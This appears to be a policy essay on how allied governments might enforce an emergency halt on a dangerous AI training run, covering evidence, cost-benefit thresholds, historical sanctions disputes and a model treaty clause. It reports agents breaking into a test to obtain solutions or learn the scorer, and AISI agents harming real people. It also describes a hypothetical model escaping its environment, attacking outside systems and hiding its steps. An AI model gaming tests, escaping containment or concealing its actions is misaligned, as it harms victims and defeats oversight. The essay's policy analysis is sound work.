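The accounts agreed that OpenAI's agents had broken in without being instructed to, but differed on the motive. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Even with the company cooperating, it took a week to establish the basic fact and six weeks to establish the motive.

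AISI moved faster when the problem was in its own systems. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test and contained the incident within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published seven days later, agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Nobody yet collects records of AI containment failures across countries. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists recommended an international body that would track these failures and eventually publish the reports. Allies with several years of those records could see whether a new incident was unusual.

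### The letter of 29 November

An honest expert warning may be highly uncertain. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

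Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises the letter's caveats. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also came from the developers' internal estimates.

Burnham read passages to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles, including independent verification, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he also offered other countries AISI's expertise. This is a reasonable response to a general warning, but it would not be enough for a halt, because the emergency laws that allies might use require a specific danger. A lawyer for the data centre would also quote the words "highly uncertain" against the minister.

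### A first week of evidence

Suppose American officials in the invented case say that the half-trained model left its test environment, attacked outside computers and hid some of its steps. The table outlines what evidence they could hand over and what the Dutch and Japanese governments could confirm, if the developer's staff cooperate.

| Time | What Washington provides | What allies can verify | What they must take on trust |
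|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The order, a one-page account, sample logs, the addresses attacked | The order is genuine, the run exists, and whether local traffic went to those addresses | That the model acted without a person directing it |
| Hour 24 | Full logs, victims' records, supervised access to a copy in Virginia | The sequence of attacks, and whether the model repeats the behaviour in a short test | Why it did so, and how other versions behave |
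| Day 7 | Staff messages, interviews, more test runs | What engineers knew, how often the behaviour recurs, whether all three sites hold the same weights | How likely a catastrophe is |

A clean result from the short test at hour 24 would be weak grounds for restarting the site. If a model misbehaved as often as AISI's agents did, in about 8 per cent of runs, ten runs would miss the behaviour about 43 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 35 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 300 if it happened in only one run in a hundred.

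### When proof comes too late

Supporters of a quick halt can reply that allies who wait for this evidence may lose the time the halt was meant to provide. The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early action may prove unnecessary and delay may leave people unprotected. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what keeps her awake is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

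The reply is strongest in the first hours, when someone could copy the weights long before any institute had run a test. An ally could reasonably cut the site's outside connections based on the hour 1 evidence. Pausing the run is more disruptive, but an ally can reverse a pause, unlike the invasion of Iraq.

Urgency becomes a weaker substitute for proof as the days pass. An ally that accepts it on the first day may hear the same argument on the thirtieth. Emergency measures can outlast the emergency, as when several governments kept their 2008 short-selling bans for months after the panic. False alarms also make the next warning harder to believe.

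The time limit should therefore depend on the evidence. An ally might pause the run for 24 hours based on the first account, extend the pause to 72 hours if the full logs arrive and match its own operator's records, and extend it again only after its experts or a trusted institute have tested the model. If Washington withheld the logs, the Dutch order would lapse on the second day. The proof needed at each step would still depend on how much a mistaken halt would harm the ally.

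## Why allies might refuse

An ally that believes the American evidence may still decline to act on it. A halt costs money and may break local contracts, and its benefit depends partly on what other countries do. Close allies have turned down smaller requests from Washington, and several reacted angrily to the directive of June 2026.

### What an ally stands to gain

A government could compare the harm a halt would prevent with the cost of the halt. A first estimate needs four numbers:

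- p, the ally's belief that the danger is real;
- r, the cut in risk that its own halt would bring if the danger is real;
- L, the loss if disaster follows;
- C, the cost of halting.

The ally should mirror the order when p × r × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / (r × L).

Suppose L is $1,000 billion, a little less than the Netherlands produces in a year, and C is $2 billion. If a Dutch halt would cut the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, r is 0.1 and the threshold for p is 2 per cent. If it would cut the risk by only one point, r is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A minister might act on a 2 per cent suspicion, but would probably need more than the first hour's evidence to reach 20 per cent.

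The value of r depends heavily on who else joins. In the invented case, once the Virginia site is off, r might be 0.01 if the Japanese site keeps going, because a Dutch halt would only slow the run. If the Japanese site stops too, the Dutch site is the last one running, and r might be 0.1.

Now suppose both governments put p at 5 per cent. A Dutch halt is then worth $5 billion if Japan also halts and $0.5 billion if it doesn't, and it costs $2 billion. Japan's figures are the same, so each government would halt if the other did, but not alone. The Dutch should go first only if they think the chance that Japan will follow is better than one in three. If each order took effect only when the other did, neither government would risk halting alone.

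The value of r can also fall if the developer rents machines in a country that has not joined the halt, much as Russian buyers found sellers in countries that had not imposed sanctions, or if somebody else already has a similar model. Solicitors Journal (2026) compares the June directive with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software was soon freely available around the world.

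The $2 billion cost is high for a brief pause. A cluster of 100,000 chips rented at $2.50 an hour each earns $18 million in 72 hours. At a cost of $18 million, even an ally with an r of 0.01 needs to believe only that the chance of real danger is 0.2 per cent. A cost in the billions would require a long halt, or large damages claims and lost investment.

The formula leaves out the consequences of refusing, such as losing access to American chips. It treats C as a single sum, although one data centre company may bear most of it while the whole country shares the benefit. It also leaves out the effect of a false alarm on later requests. On the other hand, a pause gives officials time to learn whether the danger is real.

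### Doubts about the motive

A halt order might be a pretext for helping the issuing state's own companies or punishing one that its president dislikes. Suppose Dutch officials would put p at 30 per cent if they were sure an American request was honest. If they think half of such requests would be pretexts with no danger behind them, their p falls to 15 per cent. That is too low to justify a halt if r is 0.01 but easily high enough if r is 0.1, so suspicion is most likely to cause a refusal when an ally already thinks its own halt will achieve little.

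The June directive, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, gave sceptics reasons to doubt it. Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *Former French premier warns of ‘technological war’ over US limits on AI*, recalls that Anthropic had opposed some military uses of its technology. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using it, and the company sued the government for retaliation. The French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon called the directive a political settling of scores, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. The directive also fitted its stated purpose badly, since Americans can use a method of bypassing a model's safeguards as easily as foreigners can.

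President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Both men objected to a measure that treated allies as part of the danger, though neither denied the danger itself.

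The best reply is that Washington did not use the models to reward friends. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a source who gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption, and officials who thought any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide, as it eventually did. Whether Britain asked for an exemption is disputed, and vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026) reports that the prime minister's spokesman denied it. A government seeking trade concessions would probably have offered exemptions in return.

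Allies would find an order to stop a training run easier to trust, because Americans would bear the losses first. Federal agents would already have closed the Virginia site by the time the Dutch government received a request. Dutch officials could also ask whether the United States had imposed the same limits on the developer's American rivals.

### Dependence on American AI

Before the June directive, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in systems such as power and water networks, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. All of them lost access overnight. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, complained at the VivaTech fair in Paris that the sudden "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics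 and the advanced sciences. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote on X that he wanted Fable 5 back, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*.

The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the model was extremely dangerous for two reasons: an enemy might use it against France, or France might lose access to it (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). A minister who thinks this way counts the halt itself as a harm, and so puts C much higher than the rent on idle machines.

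At the G7 summit in Evian, from 15 to 17 June, allied delegations looked for a way round the restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that they discussed having Washington name "trusted partners", either countries or companies, that could use advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences. They raised the idea mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Macron expected progress within weeks. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment.

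The summit ended without an agreement. Clubic points out that Washington would have defined the status and could have withdrawn it alone. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada welcomed the idea but nothing binding came of it. Less than two weeks later the Commerce Department lifted the controls for everyone, removing the immediate need for a scheme.

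The push for European alternatives has lasted longer. Lescure told parliament that the government would add €650 million to France 2030, its industrial investment programme. Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* reports that France also announced it would replace software from Palantir, an American data analysis company, with software from a French competitor, ChapsVision. Capital's *Miza crește la nivel european* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the suspension had shown that the rules can change overnight. Earlier in June, the Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would steer public buyers towards European cloud providers, according to Solicitors Journal.

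Money alone may not be enough. Mistral, the leading French developer, was reportedly raising funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. In The Decoder, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

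An ally's dependence on AI is a poor reason to refuse a halt on training, because nobody relies on an unfinished model yet. Dutch hospitals could keep using last year's model while a training run in the Netherlands was halted. Dependence is a much stronger reason to refuse an order to stop running a model that people already rely on. An ally could reasonably ask for an exception for hospitals and power companies before agreeing to such an order.

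### Investment at stake

Governments compete for data centres. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure. That September American technology companies pledged £31 billion to Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. A minister who closes a site at a foreign government's request may worry more about losing the next investor to another country than about three days' lost rent.

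Nobody has ordered a halt, so any estimate of how strongly one would deter investors is a guess. A country that acts alone can reasonably fear losing investment, but that fear is weaker if every likely host would issue the same order. Most of the big investors are American companies that need American chips and licences, so they may prefer a host that cooperates with Washington to one that clashes with it.

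### Courts that protected the local company

Allied courts have sometimes stopped local firms from obeying US government orders. In 1964 Fruehauf-France, two-thirds owned by the American manufacturer Fruehauf, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which was selling them to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale because US law then banned trade with China. Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to claim more than five million francs.

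The French directors went to court in *Fruehauf v Massardy*, and in May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The judges feared that breaking the contract would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The American parent still owned most of the shares but had lost control of the business, and the Treasury took no action against it.

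A court in The Hague did something similar in September 1982. Sensor, an American-owned Dutch company, had refused to deliver equipment for detecting underground oil and gas because Washington had banned its sale to the Soviet Union. The judge ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a penalty for each day of delay. He held that the United States could not treat a Dutch company as American merely because Americans owned it. If the Dutch site in the invented case belonged to an American cloud company, its managers might receive both a halt order from Virginia and a Dutch injunction to keep serving the customer.

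These rulings are weaker precedents for an emergency than they look. Both courts were protecting local firms from an order that only a foreign government had issued. If the Dutch authorities issued their own emergency order, a Dutch judge would have to apply it unless he found it unlawful, and he could weigh the danger to Dutch residents. In the French case, the judges had nothing comparable to weigh against 600 jobs.

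### The Siberian pipeline

The sharpest refusal by allied ministers came in 1982, the year of the Dutch ruling. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting equipment for the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence.

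Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. On 2 August the government used it to order four companies to ignore the American ban. One was John Brown, a Scottish engineering firm with a contract worth about £100 million. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally in Europe, said it was wrong for one powerful country to stop others from fulfilling existing contracts. France went further and requisitioned the services of Dresser France, an American-owned firm, to make it deliver its compressors, which left Le Havre by ship on 26 August.

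Washington punished the firms by cutting them off from American exports. West European governments did not give in, and Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, less than five months after extending it.

Europeans also had good reason to question American motives. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and in July 1982 he extended the grain agreement by a year. American farmers could keep selling to Moscow while Scottish engineers were supposed to lose their contracts. Allies would probably also compare a halt order with what the issuing state let its own companies do.

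In terms of the model, Britain saw almost no danger for the ban to prevent, and its large cost fell on European workers. The ban was meant to punish Moscow rather than protect Europeans from an accident, and Europe wanted the gas. An AI emergency that threatened British networks would give ministers a much larger L. The pipeline is therefore a better guide to how allies would treat an order they thought was mostly about foreign policy than to how they would respond in such an emergency.

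### The EU's blocking statute

In 1996 the EU wrote this sort of resistance into law with a blocking statute, shortly after the US Congress passed laws penalising foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute lists the American measures the EU opposes and forbids EU companies to comply with them. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those measures, and a company that suffers losses because of them can sue whoever caused the losses. A company that would be seriously harmed by disobeying the measures can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

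The first success of the EU's blocking statute was mostly diplomatic. In 1998 the United States agreed to waive parts of its sanctions laws, and the EU dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Prosecutions were rare. In 2007 Austria opened a case against a bank, BAWAG, that had closed the accounts of Cuban customers, but dropped the case after the bank got American permission and took the customers back.

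A harder test came when President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The Commission added them to the list, effective 7 August. European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks in November. EU exports to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019. Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade without dollars. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

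The difference in penalties explains much of why companies follow US sanctions even when the EU's blocking statute forbids it. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the statute. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions.

Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, within days of American sanctions returning in November 2018. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's blocking statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply with the sanctions. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply, it must prove otherwise. If it can't,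 a judge can treat the cancellation as void, unless the consequences for the company would be disproportionate. The judge should also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

The EU's blocking statute would not stop an EU data centre from obeying a halt order today, because it covers only the American laws on its list. The EU took three months to add the Iran sanctions after Trump announced them. But if Washington used halt orders in ways that Europeans saw as protectionism, the Commission could add the halt law to the list before an emergency arose. A provider in the Netherlands would then risk a lawsuit for obeying even a genuine emergency order, until the Dutch government issued a matching one.

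### Would Washington do the same for them?

Allies may also ask whether the United States would enforce their halt orders in return. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. His administration has also declined to join the testing group that France proposed to the G7. A Dutch minister may doubt that it would shut a data centre in Virginia at Dutch request.

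The United States has its own version of a blocking statute, a 1977 law that forbids American companies to take part in foreign boycotts the US government doesn't support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. It has also refused an extradition request from a close ally. In January 2020 it declined to send Anne Sacoolas, an American, back to England, where she was charged over the death of Harry Dunn, a teenage motorcyclist, because it considered that she had diplomatic immunity at the time.

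British governments objected strongly, but Britain went on extraditing suspects to the United States because it wanted them tried for its own reasons. An ally facing a dangerous model is in a similar position, since a halt on its soil protects its own people whether or not Washington reciprocates. Reciprocity matters more for long halts and repeated requests. American officials can also change course. They had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but reversed this in October after lobbying by a British minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

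### When allies gave way

Allies have often complied when refusing would have meant losing American markets or technology. If F is what an ally would lose by refusing, it acts when p × r × L + F exceeds C. If F is large enough, it acts even when p is close to zero. Britain reversed its position on Huawei after Washington changed its chip rules, and Total left Iran although its own government wanted it to stay.

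Switzerland gave the United States confidential bank records even after a Swiss court had blocked the transfer. American prosecutors were investigating UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, for helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and an indictment might have destroyed the bank. In August 2009 the Swiss government agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts, despite the country's strict bank secrecy. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in January 2010 that the government could not do this by itself, so parliament approved the agreement in June.

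This kind of pressure works best on companies, which can obey without waiting for a minister. The English cloud company in the hypothetical case needs American chips and probably has American customers, and the risk of losing them might persuade it to switch off the Dutch and Japanese sites on the first day. British ministers could try to forbid the shutdown under the 1980 act, but that would mean ordering a British company to keep a possibly dangerous system running. Threats would have less effect on a data centre owned by a state or by a company with no American business.

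Each time Washington uses its leverage, European governments have another reason to buy their chips and models elsewhere. If they do, Washington will have less leverage in the next emergency.

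## Enforcement clauses agreed in advance

Allied governments could settle many of these disputes in a treaty before an emergency, while nobody knows whose data centre will be involved. Researchers, campaigners and one AI company's chief executive have proposed such agreements or laws, and governments have signed or suggested milder ones. Most of these texts do not specify what one country must do when another orders a halt.

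### What the drafts require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people until it is safe. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires advance approval for runs above 10^22. Many existing models were trained above the upper limit, so the agreement would stop all frontier development without waiting for an emergency.

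It would also let an international technical body pause an approved training run that showed worrying behaviour, and require a government that discovered an illegal run to report and stop it. The article on training sets no deadline for either step. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors to the suspect site within 24 hours. The council starts with only the United States and China as members and orders inspections by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own sites.

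A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions or lose its AI chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the offending project. That member would have to explain its action publicly, the council would review it afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Allies don't need military threats to close data centres in each other's countries, but the draft's domestic requirements would suit them well. Each member would have to pass laws with penalties strong enough to deter its own researchers from banned work.

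*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group Control AI, proposes that governments first introduce national licences for large data centres and training runs. They would then sign a treaty that sets common prohibitions and creates an international commission to oversee them and a tribunal to settle disputes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let training above a computing threshold continue under audit. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risk became unacceptable. Such a pause is closer to an allied halt because it would depend on a finding of danger as well as on the size of the run. But governments would first have to give most of those institutes the power to stop a project.

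In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, exempting the companies from competition law so that they could agree limits on progress, and seeking an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and argues that nobody could verify a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count missiles under the Cold War arms treaties that Amodei takes as his model, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. A complete halt is easier to check, because a large site with no other work uses far less electricity once it stops.

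The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, concerns legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, reports that the government could block training as well as release through a defined administrative process. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and that an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would stop states from passing their own rules. His plan would give Washington power over training, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not, and allies would find it easier to match an order that had a clear basis in US law.

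| Proposal | Who triggers a halt | Who must act | Time limit | Evidence | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, or a member that finds an illegal run | Host government | None for a halt; 24 hours to admit inspectors | Monitoring, inspections, intelligence | US and Chinese vetoes | National penalties, sanctions, loss of chips, force |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, later an international commission | Developers and treaty members | None fixed | Licence tests, computing records | Tribunal | Loss of licence |
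| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Network of safety institutes | Developers above a threshold | None fixed | Audits of models, security and management | Not settled | Not settled |
| Amodei, part 2 | US government | Developer | None for a halt | Risk assessments, tests, evaluators on site | Administrative process | Left to Congress |

### What governments have offered

On 9 November 2026 President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video, to launch the "Paris call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers who signed it promised to design their models so that they can be interrupted. Governments promised to improve early warnings of serious incidents and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

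Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the call. According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*, the British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury Secretary took part, but their countries are not among the signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might supervise models in different ways. In the invented case, the call therefore covers the Dutch site and the engineer's home country, but not the Japanese site or the government giving the order.

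Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will sign at its summit in Miami on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact's four principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street describes the first as being able to tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", but does not specify who would step in or where. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the summit. The compact could become stronger during the year, but the G20 normally acts by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press (2026) notes.

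The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The channel could carry a warning during an emergency, but it doesn't oblige either government to act on one. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

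None of these three initiatives contains a duty to enforce another country's halt order. Among the private proposals, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and *A Narrow Path* would clearly oblige governments to stop forbidden work on their territory. The conditional treaty would need such a duty to work, because someone has to carry out the institutes' decisions. Amodei's second essay proposes duties for companies under American law but none for allies.

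### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

One environmental treaty shows how governments can make staying out costly. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they damaged the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the following decade. The negotiators worried that factories would simply move to countries that had not joined, so Article 4 restricted trade with those countries in stages:

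- From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members.
- From 1993, they could not export CFCs to non-members either.
- Also from 1993, they banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

They also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993, mainly because customs officers could not reliably identify such goods.

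South Korea, a growing exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, before the product ban took effect. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

The trade measures held partly because each government applied them at its own border, under its own customs law, without a vote on individual shipments or help from a foreign court. The bans became harder to resist as membership grew, since each new member closed another market to those outside. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made the threat credible, because once most countries had joined, members were better off imposing the restrictions than trading with the few that remained. A country that stayed out but could show it met the limits was allowed to keep trading, which made the measures harder to attack as protectionism. No country challenged them under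 world trade rules.

Funding and new chemicals also encouraged countries to join. In 1990 rich members created a fund to help poorer ones change their factories. It had up to $240 million for its first three years, a third of which depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies had meanwhile developed substitutes. Because these things happened at the same time, nobody can say exactly how many countries the trade bans persuaded.

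Allies could copy the trade rule by giving countries with a working halt law easier access to advanced chips and large cloud contracts. This would be milder than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would let only members own large clusters. It would give countries that host data centres a reason to pass a halt law, but it would take years to work and would not help in the first hours of an emergency.

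The protocol could also survive some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover. A single hidden copy of a dangerous model's weights could do much more damage to an AI agreement.

### A model clause

A treaty among allies could contain a clause like this:

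> 1. A party may invoke this clause if it has ordered a halt, has enforced the order at every affected site on its own territory, and reasonably believes that the system could cause mass casualties or severe damage in more than one country. If it has no affected site, a second party must agree.
> 2. The other parties will presume the order valid while their duty under this clause lasts.
> 3. Within one hour of confirming that the order is genuine, each party will have affected sites on its territory disconnected from outside networks. Within six hours it will order the work there to stop.
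> 4. A party may refuse only if the halt would endanger life on its territory, if the order treats its citizens or companies worse than those of the issuing state, or if the developer has no court in which to challenge the order. It must give written reasons within the six hours.
> 5. The issuing state will send a signed summary of its evidence with the order and full logs within 24 hours. Within 72 hours it will offer supervised access to the system.
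> 6. The issuing state will pay data centre operators for idle machines. It will also compensate the developer if an independent panel finds that the order was unfounded.
> 7. The duty ends after 24 hours if the logs have not arrived, and after 72 hours in any case. It ends at once if the issuing state withdraws the order. A party may continue the halt under its own law.
> 8. A party may not invoke this clause until it has passed the laws needed to carry out the other parties' orders.
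> 9. The parties will rehearse these steps at least once a year.

### Who can pull the trigger

The strongest party could abuse the clause. Most orders would come from Washington, which might use one against a foreign rival of an American company. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar criticism of Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, a technology entrepreneur, who thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point because nothing restrains the officials with the power to stop AI.

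The requirement to halt at home first discourages abuse, because the issuing state has to stop its own companies' work before asking anyone else to act. It would not restrain Washington if the run were entirely in the Netherlands, so in that case the clause also requires a second government's agreement. Allies could still face diplomatic pressure to agree. But a small country can also use the clause, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft that country would depend on two great powers agreeing.

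### Presuming the order is valid

One government's mistaken order could stop machines in several countries. At the rent assumed earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, ten false alarms of 72 hours each would cost about $180 million, which is bearable. The greater danger is that officials would stop taking orders seriously. The treaty could therefore suspend the presumption for any state that issued two unfounded orders in a year, until the other parties voted to restore it.

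Governments have accepted a similar presumption before, in the oil-sharing agreement that created the International Energy Agency in 1974. If its secretariat finds that members have lost at least 7 per cent of their oil supply, they must cut demand and share what is left, unless a special majority votes against it. In the agency's first fifty years, members never used the full sharing system, preferring to negotiate joint releases from their oil stocks, as they did in 1991 and 2022. Allies might likewise negotiate by telephone instead of using the halt clause. A mandatory disconnection within the first hour would at least protect the weights during those talks.

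### The six-hour deadline

Under this clause, an official on duty would have six hours to check that the order was genuine and consider three grounds for refusal. The harder judgment about the danger would come within the next three days. This answers the objection, which ministers may raise, that nobody can responsibly judge an AI emergency in six hours. Britain's urgent sanctions procedure already lets ministers act on an ally's decision before building their own case.

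The first hour is harder to defend, because someone could copy the weights in less time than that. But a shorter legal deadline would probably help little, since the duty officer still has to confirm the order and reach the operator. Operators could instead agree in advance to disconnect on the first telephone call.

### Grounds for refusal

An ally that wants to avoid enforcing a halt order could claim that almost any halt would endanger a hospital. This excuse would be weak for an unfinished model. For a model already in use, the ally should refuse only as far as needed to keep the hospital service running, and stop everything else.

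The clause also needs a penalty for refusing in bad faith. The independent panel could recommend suspending a country's easier access to chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined it. This might favour the United States, which controls most of the chips. The panel should therefore exclude both the issuing state and the state that refused, and the United States would have to accept that it could not impose the penalty alone. An American administration might well reject that condition, but without it allies would have little reason to trust the panel.

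### Evidence and evaluators

The evidence may be secret, and the people checking it may have their own interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and that the company is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Allies could avoid such conflicts of interest by using government experts, or by adopting the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft that both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors.

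Some governments are better prepared for this work than others. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at about $10 million, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Allies would probably have to rely on British experts to check an American claim, at least at first. Secrecy is a harder problem. If the issuing state won't show the logs even to a cleared inspector, the clause releases its allies after a day.

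### Who pays

A government that expects a large bill may hesitate to issue an order when delay is most dangerous, but the rent for idle machines is small beside the harm that could justify a halt. Under the clause, operators are paid whether or not the danger proves real, because they may have done nothing wrong. The developer is paid only if the order was unfounded, and the treaty could limit its claim to computing and restart costs.

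Congress would also need to set money aside beforehand, because the US government cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Allies might reasonably ask for proof of that funding before signing.

### Expiry

Seventy-two hours may be too short to understand a dangerous system, and a developer might simply wait for the halt to expire. The limit applies only to the treaty duty, so the Dutch government could continue the halt under its emergency law once it had examined the logs. If it was still unconvinced after three days with the evidence, forcing it to continue would turn a temporary measure into open-ended control by another government. Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body tighten computing limits on its own for 30 days, but that is too long for allies to accept one government's unreviewed judgment.

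### Why the order cannot take effect by itself

The simplest treaty would give a partner's order the force of law everywhere at once, but constitutions prevent this. The US Supreme Court set out the American limit in *Medellín v Texas* (2008). The World Court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of José Medellín and other Mexicans because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The justices held that neither the World Court's judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not made such judgments enforceable in American courts.

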